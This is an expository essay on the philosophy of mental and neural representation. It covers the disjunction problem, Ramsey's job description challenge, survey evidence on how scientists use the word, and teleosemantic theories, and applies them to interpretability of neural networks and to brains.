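# Representations inside neural networks and brains: what content attributions explain

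## What it means for an internal state to represent something

Representation is the relation between a state inside a system and what that state stands for. Neuroscientists say that a group of brain cells represents a face or a place. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs, say that a pattern of numbers inside a language model represents a position on a game board. Both groups treat such descriptions as explanations of behaviour. For example, they might say that a rat turned left because its brain represented the food as being to the left. Philosophers disagree about what would make such a description true, and about whether it adds anything to a full account of the causes.

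Suppose an interpretability researcher studies a network that processes photographs of animals and reports, "This direction represents that the animal is a horse." This example raises most of the difficulties in explaining what it means for an internal state to represent something.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units. For a given photograph, every unit takes on a number, called its activation. The activations in a layer of n units form a list of numbers, or vector, (a₁, …, aₙ), which can be pictured as a point in n-dimensional space. A second vector (d₁, …, dₙ) specifies a direction in that space, and the sum a₁d₁ + … + aₙdₙ measures how far the point lies along that direction. Early work on image classifiers looked for single units that stood for red or for a vertical edge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg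 and colleagues, 2025) reports that many researchers now think larger networks spread such properties across many units, as nearly perpendicular directions. At a minimum, a horse direction is one for which the sum is high for photographs of horses and low for other photographs.

Researchers can measure whether a network has such a direction. Saying that the network "represents" something usually means more than that, although in machine learning it sometimes does not. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes a thin usage in which any intermediate activation counts as a representation. Harding takes a richer usage from the philosophy of cognitive science. Unlike the thin one, it supports statements such as "if the system had not represented this property, it would have failed the task". The rest of the vocabulary of representation belongs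 to this richer usage.

### Vehicle and content

The researcher's report refers to an activation along a direction inside the network and to a state of affairs outside it. Philosophers call the activation, which has causes and effects, the vehicle. Its content is what it is about, in this case that the animal is a horse. The content determines when the vehicle is accurate, so this activation is accurate if the animal is a horse and inaccurate if it is a donkey.

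Taken literally, the report is slightly inaccurate. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, distinguishes contents that correspond to whole states of affairs, such as "a cab is approaching", from the contents of concepts, such as "dog", which can only form part of such a thought. A high activation along a direction for one photograph could be true or false, whereas the direction itself is a standing part of the network and resembles the word "horse", which is neither. Harding accounts for this difference by treating the whole set of activation vectors that a task's inputs produce as representing a property, and a single vector as representing that property correctly or incorrectly for a single input.

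Interpretability researchers often say "feature" where philosophers would say "representation", and they use the word for both vehicles and contents. A 2024 post by Williams, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that weights connect features to one another, which implies that features are inside the network, but they also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features", which implies that features are in the photograph. Elhage and colleagues, in 2022, mostly meant properties such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but also described features as directions. The ambiguity matters because the two meanings go with different research questions. We are asking about content when we ask whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things, and about vehicles when we ask which layer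 contains the curve detectors. A researcher can answer the second question convincingly and still be wrong about what the vehicles stand for.

### Parts and whole systems

If a direction represents that the animal is a horse, it does not follow that the network believes this. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explanations that concern people, their sensations and their activities from explanations at "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the distinction with a person who recognises a famous painting and a brain region, the fusiform gyrus, that recognises faces. The verb is the same, but the second use ascribes the capacity to a part of the person. Cognitive psychology relies on ascriptions of this second kind. In 1974, for example, Baddeley and Hitch explained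 how people do mental arithmetic by positing one component that rehearses speech-like sounds, another that handles visual and spatial information, and a third that coordinates the other two.

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to apply psychological terms to parts of a brain. Wittgenstein held that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can see or be blind, and Bennett and Hacker (2003) accused cognitive psychologists of assuming that a term which applies to a whole must also apply to its parts. Dennett replied in 2007 that parts of brains have been found, surprisingly, to engage in processes so much like guessing and deciding that stretching the ordinary words is justified. The objection seems strongest against verbs such as "judge" and "prefer". It has less force against "represent", which already applies to things that aren't people, such as maps.

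Much recent work on language models deliberately stays at the sub-personal level. Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that representations partly drive these models' behaviour, but leaves open whether the models have beliefs, concepts or understanding. The horse direction is also sub-personal, so we can ask what it represents without first deciding whether the network has a mind.

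### Derived and intrinsic content

The comparison with maps is problematic because a map represents a city only to people who read it. William Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) discusses this problem in its opening chapter. A road sign has derived content, which means that its content depends on how drivers and road authorities interpret it. Driftwood that happens to spell out a message on an empty beach means nothing until somebody uses it. Most philosophers have supposed that thoughts instead have intrinsic, or "original", content, because nobody has to assign a meaning to a thought such as "Columbus is the capital of Ohio".

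Dennett denies that anything, including a thought, has intrinsic content. He also saw that this denial creates a problem for psychology. If every representation needs a user who understands it, then an explanation that puts representations in the brain must also put an interpreter there. That interpreter has its own representations, which need another interpreter, and so on without end. Dennett proposed breaking the interpreter down into less and less capable components, until the remaining ones need no understanding.

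Other philosophers look for content, or something close to it, in nature. Fred Dretske argued that the rings of a tree carry information about its age whether or not anyone notices. But Martínez finds it awkward to call the rings representations, since nothing in the tree reads them.

The researcher chose the label "horse" for the direction after looking at the photographs that activated it strongly, but the network would have run the same way under any other label or none. If the label is all there is to the content, then "it represented a horse" describes how the researcher thinks about the network, much as a false sentence in an encyclopaedia misleads only through its readers. Many philosophers want an account of what the activation represents for the system that contains it, so that the system can be wrong by its own standards. Theories of content disagree mainly about whether any such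 account succeeds.

### The cow at night

The obvious place to look for content that owes nothing to interpreters is correlation. Smoke carries information about fire, and activation along the horse direction carries information about horses. The usual measure is mutual information, which Yetman defines as

I(R, Z) = H(R) − H(R|Z)

where H(R) is the entropy of R, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(R|Z) is the surprise that remains once the value of Z is known. If R and Z are independent, the result is zero. The measure is symmetrical: if activations carry information about horses, horses carry just as much information about activations. Representation runs only one way, so the two cannot be the same thing, but one might still hope that correlation picks out *what* a state represents once it is clear which item is the vehicle.

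A well-known example suggests that correlation alone cannot determine what an internal state represents. Someone looks out of a window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue published online, applies the example to a network with a horse vector that also becomes active for a photograph of a cow at night. We would naturally say that the network has made a mistake. But if the vector represents whatever it correlates with, its content is "horse or cow at night". The animal in the photograph fits that content, so the network has made no mistake.

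Suppose a set of 1,000 photographs contains 500 of horses, 20 of cows at night and 480 of other animals in daylight. The activation is high for every horse and every cow at night, and low for everything else. Its entropy, counted as high or low, is then about 1.00 bit. Its mutual information with "horse" is about 0.88 bits, because knowing that an animal is not a horse leaves some doubt about the activation. Its mutual information with "horse or cow at night" is the full 1.00 bit. So a researcher who assigns whichever content correlates best will choose the disjunction over "horse". Any error can be reclassified as correct in this way, because one can always widen the content to include the misclassified case. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, a name that Martínez traces to Jerry Fodor.

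*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, in Dretske's early sense of information, a state can carry the information that p only if p is true. If representing were just carrying such information, no representation could be false. Looser notions of information avoid this consequence, but a looser correlation still fits the disjunction at least as well as it fits "horse".

One solution is to count only the correlations that hold in good conditions, such as daylight. In Martínez's example, tree rings match years only if the tree escaped severe drought and fire. But this solution needs a standard for which conditions are good. A researcher who excludes night-time photographs because the direction means "horse" has already assumed what the direction represents. Many philosophers therefore base the standard on what natural selection or training shaped the state to do.

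A reader of the dialogue proposed a different repair, which looks for the mistake in what the system predicts next. If the activation makes the observer confident that a torch will reveal a horse, and the torch reveals a cow, the observer was wrong. If the activation instead leads the observer to expect brown fur and black-and-white patches equally, then "horse or cow at night" was a fair description of its content. This proposal ties error to something observable, but it may not remove the problem, because the later state that predicts brown fur must also have a content, and someone could widen that content too.

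### Three criteria and a challenge

Correlation is therefore too weak on its own, and most accounts add further requirements. Harding states three that many philosophers of cognitive science accept in some form:

- Information: the pattern of activations carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

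A horse direction that later layers ignored would meet the information criterion but fail the use criterion. If the direction's content were "horse or cow at night", its activation in response to a cow at night would not be an error. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, without claiming that they are necessary and sufficient, and then turns them into experimental tests. The criteria are also open to dispute. Yetman lists four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, and the possibility of error is not among them.

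Ramsey's job description challenge makes a different demand. Anyone who calls an internal state a representation must explain what it does in the system *as* a representation. Ramsey compares this to a biologist who claims that an organ contains a pump but, when asked how it pumps, answers that it absorbs a chemical, which describes a sponge. Similarly, a theorist who explains that a state responds reliably to horses and then affects later states has described a causal relay, like a switch in a circuit. A state could fit that description without being *about* horses.

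The question of what makes a state a representation differs from the question of what fixes its content. Someone can know that the Earth's magnetic field makes a compass needle point north without knowing how people use the needle to find their way, which is what makes it a representation. Ramsey thinks psychologists can leave the question of content to philosophers for a while, but not the question of what makes a state a representation. If responding reliably to something were enough to represent it, representations would be nearly everywhere. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* lists some of the cases that Ramsey attributes to this lax standard: edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, fly-detecting cells in frogs and the prey-detecting mechanism of the Venus flytrap.

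Ramsey concluded in 2007 that theories built on neural networks mostly fail the challenge, while classical theories of cognition, which posit inner symbols that work as parts of a model of the world, mostly meet it. Networks have changed a great deal since then, but the argument does not depend on how large or capable they are, so it applies to the horse direction as much as to the small networks he had in mind.

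The criterion for meeting the challenge is less clear than it looks. Every effect of the horse activation follows from its numerical value and the weights of the later layers, so its relation to actual horses has no additional effect. Ramsey therefore asks only that content be "relevant" to what the state does, without specifying what "relevant" means. Yetman illustrates what it might mean with a paper map of Toronto. The match between the map and the city's streets helps explain why a visitor who steers by it arrives, but not why the map can soak up spilled milk. Ward (2026) extends the challenge to states that direct behaviour towards an outcome, and argues that their content belongs in an explanation only when the state can help bring about the outcome through different sorts of behaviour.

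The main views of content can be read as different answers to the cow case and to Ramsey's challenge. On the teleosemantic view, the activation is about horses because selection or training gave it, or the parts of the system that produce or use it, a function that concerns horses. By that standard, the activation is in error when a cow at night triggers it. The mechanistic view ties content to the activation's causal role in the computation behind the system's behaviour. Defenders of structural representation look at a whole set of states, and hold that it represents when the relations among its members mirror relations among the things represented, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Deflationists accept that the activation is a real cause, but regard "horse" as a description that researchers attach to it to explain the system, and think there is no further relation between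 the activation and horses to discover.

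## What researchers mean by the word: surveys and reviews of usage

The accounts of content introduced so far come mostly from philosophers, and the scientists whose claims they are about may mean something else by "represents". The philosophers Favela and Machery tried to find out by experiment. In a discussion published by Middlebrooks (2025), Favela recalls that the term seemed to mean very different things in different literatures in neuroscience and cognitive science.

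### A survey experiment

Favela and Machery surveyed neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers for *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023). They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. They excluded some of the 736 people who completed the survey, such as those who gave the same number throughout. Judging from the degrees of freedom in their statistical tests, about 520 people remained: roughly 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

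Each respondent read four short accounts of experiments in which researchers recorded brain activity while people looked at pictures of things like faces and houses. For each account, respondents rated six descriptions of the activity, from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). In three, the activity stands for something: it represents the stimulus, is about it, or identifies it. Two are causal: the activity responds to the stimulus, or processes it. The sixth is that the activity carries information about the stimulus.

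Scientists rated the six descriptions differently, although Favela and Machery had predicted that they would treat them all alike. In the three scenarios that did not involve a mistake by the brain, the choice of description accounted for about a fifth of the variation in ratings. Neuroscientists and psychologists accepted "responds to", "processes" and "carries information about". They hesitated over "represents", for which the average answer in the first scenario was "neither agree nor disagree". The answers clustered around that midpoint rather than splitting into two opposed camps. Yet when Favela and Machery asked the same people whether cognition involves representations, an overwhelming majority said yes.

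In three of the scenarios, different respondents read different versions, so that Favela and Machery could see which details mattered:

- Scale: the recording came either from a single neuron or from a whole brain area, measured with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). This made no detectable difference.
- Specificity: the area responded only to faces, or to houses as well. Respondents agreed somewhat more with the six descriptions overall when the area responded only to faces. For "represents" alone, the change moved psychologists by about 0.3 standard deviations and had no clear effect on neuroscientists.
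- Function: respondents either learned only that the area's activity correlated with faces, or also saw how the area fitted into a larger network for recognising them. This had no detectable effect on "represents".

In the remaining scenario, all participants read that an area that responds to faces had, on one occasion, responded to a house. Favela and Machery expected scientists to call this a misrepresentation. On average, neuroscientists and psychologists did not, and philosophers were less reluctant to do so.

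These scenarios come close to Harding's three criteria of information, use and misrepresentation, but the scientists' answers show little sign of those criteria. Favela and Machery conclude that the scientists' concept is imprecise, perhaps too imprecise to separate representations from natural signs such as smoke. They think this could make some disputes impossible to resolve. For example, brain scans show activity in motor areas when people retrieve certain concepts, and critics reply that this activity is incidental to the concept. It is hard to see how to settle this dispute when nobody has said what makes activity a representation. Favela and Machery suggest that scientists should either reform the concept or eliminate it, without choosing between the two. In *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, Favela and Machery (2024) add that scientists could also keep a concept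 that is "unclear" and "confused", as biologists have done with "gene", partly because a looser word is easier to share across disciplines.

The evidence of imprecision is weaker than it first appears. Someone who is unsure whether an area represents faces has no reason to say that it misrepresented a house, and one stray response may just be noise. A neutral answer could mean either "I don't know what representation requires" or "this description leaves out the evidence I would need". The function scenario partly separates these readings, but it only described and pictured the area's place in a network. It did not include an experiment in which altering the area's activity changed what a person saw.

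A survey of usage can show what speakers commit themselves to. Given these results, a reader who finds "this area represents faces" in a neuroscience paper can infer that the area responds to faces and carries information about them, but cannot safely infer that the author thinks the area could misrepresent a face. A survey cannot establish whether brains contain representations, even though a large majority of respondents said that cognition involves them. Chemists had a theoretical use for "phlogiston", although it turned out not to exist, and "gene" remained useful despite its imprecision.

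Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the survey, objects that Favela and Machery's conclusion depends on assuming that the concept is meant to sort brain activity into representations and everything else. Researchers use fluid mechanics to model traffic without believing that traffic is a fluid, and a survey asking them whether it is one would not show why the concept is useful to them. Richmond would rather test what scientists can predict or explain once they have described a system in representational terms. This seems right about scientific concepts in general, but it does less to defend a statement such as "the rat turned left because its brain represented the food as being to the left" if the speaker means it as a literal account of the causes.

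### Information, usability and use

Richmond also co-wrote *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review in which philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists examine how each field uses the concept of representation. They distinguish four aspects of an internal state, without trying to define representation. A rat searching a maze for food can illustrate these aspects.

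A state in the rat's brain carries information about the maze if it depends statistically on some feature of the maze. The information is useful if it bears on the rat's goals. The location of the food is useful, for example, while the texture of the walls matters only if the rat might climb out. The information is in a usable format if later stages can extract it, which researchers often test with a linear decoder. The retina's output, for instance, contains information about which object is in view, but a simple decoder can recover that information only after the brain has processed it further. Finally, the state is used if it affects later stages or the rat's behavior.

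Baker and colleagues use these aspects to describe three levels at which researchers work: representations as information, as usable, and as used. Because each level serves different research projects, they don't regard the later ones as more correct.

**Representations as information.** At this level, any state that depends on something represents it, much as in the thin usage that Harding describes. Machine-learning researchers use the word this way when they call a hidden layer's activity a representation of the network's input, and neuroscientists do when they say that cells in the primary visual cortex represent edges because their firing correlates with edges. This usage lets researchers study, for example, how much irrelevant information a layer discards, without arguing about whether the layer "really" represents anything.

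As with the cow at night, correlation alone doesn't determine what a state represents or when it misrepresents. An edge-detecting cell's firing also correlates with boundaries between objects and with small elements of texture, so if correlation were enough, the cell would represent all of these at once. People wearing glasses that flip the visual image at first reach to the wrong side of an object, although their visual systems carry as much information about its position as anyone else's. Imagined objects are also hard to explain by correlation, since there may be nothing in the world for the state to depend on.

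**Representations as usable.** Here the information must be relevant to a goal, in a format the system could use, or both. Baker and colleagues give the example of an image network trained only to categorise objects. Its intermediate layers are said to represent an object's pose because a linear decoder can recover the pose from them but not from the input or output layers. A similar claim in neuroscience is that the fusiform face area represents whether something is a face, but not whose face it is.

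This level allows for error. People often see electrical sockets as faces. Suppose that the fusiform face area responds to a socket exactly as it does to a face. Correlation would again point to the disjunction "face or socket". If the area's task is to identify other people, its response to the socket is a mistake. But this solution depends entirely on the choice of task. A researcher who thinks the task is to detect face-like patterns will find no mistake, and Baker and colleagues accept that nothing at this level settles disagreements about the task or about which decoder is appropriate. Decoding also doesn't show whether the system uses the information, so it supports an account of how the system could work rather than how it actually works.

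**Representations as used.** At this level, a state must have a causal role in what the system does. To claim in this sense that a language model represents a semantic concept, a researcher has to show that changing the relevant state predictably changes the model's output. In neuroscience, the claim that area MT, a region of visual cortex, represents the direction of motion rests partly on experiments in which interventions on MT changed monkeys' judgements about moving dots. Researchers can also look for the source of a particular error. If a hand reaches for an object that isn't there, they can look for an internal state that had the effects it would have had if the object were there.

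Causal evidence still may not determine content. Researchers have known for decades that part of the frog's brain, the optic tectum, responds to small dark moving spots and mediates the frog's attempts to catch prey, but they still debate whether its activity means something like "frog food" or "small moving object". This level also leaves out states that don't yet do anything. A person who has memorised the sounds of a foreign phrase may be unable to use it until they learn the language, but the stored phrase could help explain how they learn.

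If representations are useful, they must be useful to something. By a "user", Baker and colleagues mean whatever process takes the state as input and performs the task in question, such as the next brain area or the whole rat. This is a more modest idea than the inner interpreter that worried Dennett. Since researchers can describe a system's tasks in several ways, they can also identify several users, and may attribute different contents depending on which they choose. Baker and colleagues think that with so many legitimate notions available, it matters less which one is *really* representation. It is still a factual question whether a brain or network has the structure that a particular claim attributes to it.

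The three levels explain much of the disagreement, but they only partly fit the survey. Someone who uses "represents" to mean "carries information about" should have accepted both descriptions equally readily in Favela and Machery's scenarios. If the scientists fell into groups, each firmly committed to one level, we might also expect the answers to "represents" to form more than one cluster. The mismatch may be because researchers change levels with the project at hand, and a short scenario gave them no project to go on.

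At a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster about the level at which they thought about representations and the level at which they published. The answers varied, but nobody reported publishing at a higher level than the one at which they thought. Some thought about use but published on usability. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and the visitors had just heard the levels explained. Still, it fits the suspicion that researchers often mean more by "represents" than their published evidence supports.

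### Whether to tolerate the ambiguity

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that neuroscientists should accept much of the ambiguity for now. In their view, the concept is meant to help explain how nervous systems implement capacities such as perception, memory and decision-making, and nobody yet knows what form successful explanations will take. They might appeal to single neurons, to properties of networks or to patterns of activity over time. It is also unclear which features of the environment will matter, and what exactly counts as "working memory" or "decision-making". A precise definition would therefore rule out possible explanations before there is evidence against them.

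Other philosophers have defended imprecise concepts by pointing to their benefits, such as helping researchers with different methods work together. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa allow that this may be true, but they mainly argue that the ambiguity can't yet be removed. They reject using the word for purely social or professional gain.

They use the retina to illustrate the role of explanation. Pressing on a closed eye produces flashes of light, which shows that retinal neurons respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists still say that these neurons represent light, because only the response to light is conventionally connected with the function of vision. So scientists sometimes draw finer distinctions in practice than their survey answers suggest.

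In a comment on the article, a reader asks how scientists will recognise success if the goal is unspecified, and how any number of correlations between firing rates and stimuli could establish what something *means*. The first objection seems mistaken, since Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa do specify the goal and leave open only the form of the explanations that would achieve it. The second is harder to answer. In the retinal case, the function of vision is the basis for saying that the content is light rather than pressure, but deciding whether function is the right basis for assigning content requires a theory as well as further recordings.

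Poth and Schuster (2026), in *Mental, scientific, and artificial representations*, argue that the concept of representation used in AI differs fundamentally from those used in cognitive science and scientific modelling in three respects: semantic content, the ability to misrepresent, and use. Sprevak and Fallon, summarising the argument in *Intro to the Symposium*, say that people commonly assume the representations found in modern AI are of the same kind as those that cognitive scientists posit, or those that scientists use as models.

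Their thesis fits one common usage in machine learning well, in which a hidden layer represents its input merely because it is a function of that input. On this usage, the layer needs no determinate content, cannot misrepresent its input and need not affect anything downstream. The thesis seems less convincing for AI research as a whole. Baker and colleagues note that interpretability researchers increasingly intervene on internal states to explain what models do, which makes these researchers' claims more like those of neuroscientists who stimulate a brain area and observe the animal's behaviour.

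The two positions are compatible, since a researcher can leave the concept open within neuroscience and still object to carrying conclusions over from AI. The practical danger is that researchers may switch between senses of the word without noticing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* identifies such a shift in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the representations of different AI models are converging because reality has a unified structure. In machine learning, the word usually refers to encodings that help a system learn and generalise, but here it takes on some of the meaning it has in debates about minds. Comparisons between networks and brains carry a similar risk. According to Baker and colleagues, almost all existing quantitative tools for comparing representations across systems measure information or its format, so a close match between a network layer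 and a brain area does not show that the two systems use the information in the same way.

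## The teleosemantic view: content from selection and function

Neuroscientists say that cells in the retina represent light and not pressure, although both make the cells fire, because the retina is for seeing. Teleosemantics (from the Greek *telos*, "goal") generalizes this reasoning. It holds that what a state represents depends on what the state is for, or on what the parts of the system that produce or use it are for. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as by far the most popular research program that tries to explain content without relying on an interpreter.

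### From selection to error

The theory needs a notion of purpose that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, and most of its defenders take one from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, while the noise gave those ancestors no advantage. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and the noise is a by-product. In general, an item's function is the effect that explains why selection preserved items of its type.

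The history that gives something its function has to be one of selection. It isn't enough that an effect helps to keep its cause in place. Larry Wright, who gave the first developed version of this analysis in the 1970s, proposed that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a counterexample that Wright later conceded. A man grips a pole, and an electric current runs through him and prevents him from letting go. His grip conducts the current and continues because it does, but nobody would say that conducting electricity is its function.

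Something can have a function of this kind without performing it. A diseased pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because the function depends on what earlier glands did for the animals that had them. Teleosemantic theories treat misrepresentation as the same sort of failure. Suppose a state in an animal's brain has the function of occurring when a horse is present. If a cow at night triggers it, the state has failed to do what explains its existence, and so it misrepresents the cow as a horse. The teleosemantic answer to the disjunction problem is that the state's content doesn't widen to "horse or cow at night", because responding to cows played no part in its history of success. Calling the response a failure is a description, like calling a heart defective, and doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything.

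### The frog's prey detector

Frogs dart out their tongues at anything suitably small, dark and moving that crosses their field of view. The cells that respond to such things are a standard test case for theories of content. The difficulty is that in the ponds where frogs evolved, most small, dark, moving things were flies, and flies are food. A detector that helped ancestral frogs by firing at flies was therefore also firing at food and at small, dark, moving things, and any of the three is a plausible description of what the detector is for.

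A frog's prey detector might represent flies, food, or small dark moving things. Suppose it fires at a pellet that a researcher flicks past the frog. If it represents flies or food, it has made an error, but if it represents small dark moving things, it has worked correctly and the frog was unlucky. If it fires at an edible beetle, it is in error if it represents flies but not if it represents food. Selection alone doesn't determine which content is correct, because it favoured the same frogs under every description, so each teleosemantic theory adds a claim about which part of the selection history fixes content.

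Fred Dretske's theory starts from what the state indicated. In his strict sense, a state R indicates a condition C if the probability of C given R is 1, assuming certain background conditions. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it would stop doing so if squirrels began to ring doorbells that people had made out of nuts. A state comes to *represent* C when learning, or a similar process, recruits it to control a movement because it indicates C. From then on it has the function of indicating C, even when it fails to do so. If ancestral ponds contained a few drifting seeds, the frog's state never strictly indicated food. At most it indicated a small dark moving thing, so it doesn't misrepresent the pellet.

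One could relax the definition to accept probabilities below 1, but then the state would indicate flies, food and dark specks to different degrees, with no way to decide which degree matters. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, presents this as a dilemma. Strict indication makes content definite but requires assuming, falsely, that animals never make mistakes while learning, and loosening it to allow those mistakes makes the content indefinite.

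Dretske had noticed a related difficulty with certain ocean bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which draw them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions. But their function may only be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they do correctly. Dretske replied in 1986 that a state has a definite content only in a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant condition, because then no fixed list of nearby signals could be the content instead. Loewer objected that the list is complete once the creature dies. The requirement also seems to rule out definite content in innate detectors like the frog's, and Dretske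 later kept it only for contents that explain behaviour.

Ruth Millikan looks at the consumer of a representation, the system that uses it. When a beaver splashes its tail, the consumers are the nearby beavers that dive for cover. One consumer inside the frog is the system that catches prey. Ancestral versions of that system helped frogs survive only when there was food where the frog snapped, so the content is "there's frog food", and the pellet causes an error. The detector never had to be reliable, just right often enough for the frog to benefit. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same idea to monkeys' calls, where the behaviour of the monkeys that hear a call determines its truth condition.

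Critics object that Millikan's contents are too specific. An infected fly doesn't nourish a frog, and a frog that snaps at a fly with a crow nearby may be eaten before it can digest the fly. Perhaps the content should then be "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan counts only conditions that normally vary with the representation. This excludes constants such as gravity and oxygen, but less clearly excludes infection, which differs from fly to fly.

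Paul Pietroski imagines colour-blind creatures, the kimu, in which a mutation gives some members a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because of this protection. On Millikan's theory, the brain state therefore means something like "no snorf here", even though kimu may never have seen a snorf and would join a group of them standing around a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. She holds that a state can represent a property other than the one that causes it, since a tortoise can presumably think of its food as food even though it can't see that the food is nutritious. That seems right about tortoises, but the kimu's behaviour around the flag is much easier to explain if the state represents red.

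Karen Neander, whose main statement of the theory is *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), looks instead at the producer of the representation and asks what it was selected to respond to. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It can't respond to nutritional value, so the content is "small dark moving thing". Neander argues from scientific practice. Mainstream theories of vision hold that the visual system represents the visible surfaces of objects before it represents anything hidden behind them, and a view on which the frog's cells represent only nutritional value would not fit these theories. Neander's account still allows for error, since a damaged detector that fired at a cow would be misrepresenting it.

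The drawback is that the detector's response to a pellet no longer counts as an error. Mark Rowlands suggests a way to reduce this problem by separating the functions of a system's components from those of the whole animal. The frog as a whole may have the function of catching food and fail at it when it swallows a pellet, even though its visual cells have responded as they should.

Nicholas Shea starts with the role that representations play in explanations. On his account, a system performs a task by processing internal states that bear relations to the world it can exploit, such as correlation. Processes such as natural selection and learning stabilise the task's outcome, so the system comes to produce it robustly. For the frog, the stabilised outcome is getting fed, and the detector's correlation with food explains this outcome most directly. Its correlation with small dark things helps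 only because those things were usually food. The account therefore seems to favour Millikan's answer for a detector that directly triggers a snap, but it could assign visible properties as the content of earlier processing stages if the frog's success depended on comparing or combining those properties.

According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that no one has yet solved this problem convincingly. Part of the disagreement may be about what needs explaining. "Small dark moving thing" helps explain how a frog's detector sorts its inputs, and "food" helps explain why frogs with such detectors survived. If so, a researcher who attributes content on teleosemantic grounds should say which of the two they are trying to explain.

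### Choosing content by mutual information

Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, combines functions with mutual information, introduced earlier. In this theory, a system's function determines a list of candidate items in the environment, and a representation's content is the candidate with which it shares the most mutual information. Heemskerk argues that parts of neuroscience already rely on this theory implicitly, mainly research on how people recognise faces and objects.

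Suppose 1,000 things appear in front of a frog: 400 flies, 100 other edible insects, 100 drifting seeds, and 400 things that are large or still. The flies, other insects and seeds are all small, dark and moving. The frog's detector fires at 95% of each of these three kinds and at 5% of everything else, or 590 times. The entropy of whether it fires is 0.98 bits. Knowing whether a small dark moving thing is present leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about its firing, so the mutual information is 0.69 bits. The same calculation gives lower figures for the other two candidates, flies and edible insects.

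| Candidate content | Cases | Firings when present | Firings when absent | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dark moving thing | 600 | 570 | 20 | 0.69 bits |
| Food | 500 | 475 | 115 | 0.44 bits |
| Fly | 400 | 380 | 210 | 0.30 bits |

By this measure the detector represents small dark moving things, as Neander would say. The 95 firings at seeds are correct, and the 20 firings at large or still things are errors. The example also shows why Heemskerk needs functions. Suppose those 20 things were the only leaves at dusk in the set. The candidate "small dark moving thing or leaf at dusk" would then score highest, at 0.80 bits, as "horse or cow at night" did earlier. Heemskerk leaves it off the list because the list should contain only items that could help explain the capacity under study. Here that capacity is catching prey, and responding to leaves does not help explain it.

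Heemskerk uses Robert Cummins's notion of function, in which a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the whole system, whatever the part's history. This makes functions easier to establish, because a scientist can study the system as it is now. It also departs from most teleosemantics, and it is hard to see how a part could malfunction if its function is just what it currently contributes. Heemskerk argues that misrepresentation is still possible, and in the example it is, because the detector's link to its best candidate is imperfect. But the result depends heavily on which capacity someone chooses to analyse.

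### What training selects

Nobody bred the horse direction from the animal-photograph example, but it does have a history. In gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, a program measures how bad the network's outputs are by a number called the loss. It calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts every weight accordingly:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where w is a weight, L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over a large number of examples.

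Training differs from natural selection in that there is only one network, which changes gradually, and no population in which some members leave more offspring than others. Justin Garson has argued, with neurons in mind, that selection can happen without copying, when some things are kept and others are lost. Training may count as selection in this sense, since weight changes that lower the loss tend to last. It could also be called a kind of learning, which some leading theories accept as a separate source of functions. Either description seems good enough. The heart has a function because one of its effects explains why it is there, and the weights' effect on the loss likewise explains why they have the values they have.

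Training adjusts weights, however, while the researcher's claim was about a direction in the space of activations. The direction has the function of indicating horses only if training gave the weights that produce and read it their values because it carried information about horses. Some directions may be by-products, like the noise of the heart, and a strong correlation in the finished network cannot rule this out. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, the dialogue that introduced the horse vector, John Wentworth and Steve Petersen conclude that researchers who want to know what a vector represents would have to study the pressures on it during training as well as what it does afterwards. Otherwise, they may think a vector that responds to horses and a few cows has a mixed meaning, when the network is misrepresenting those cows as horses. Wentworth regards this as one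 workable approach to misrepresentation, but not necessarily the right one.

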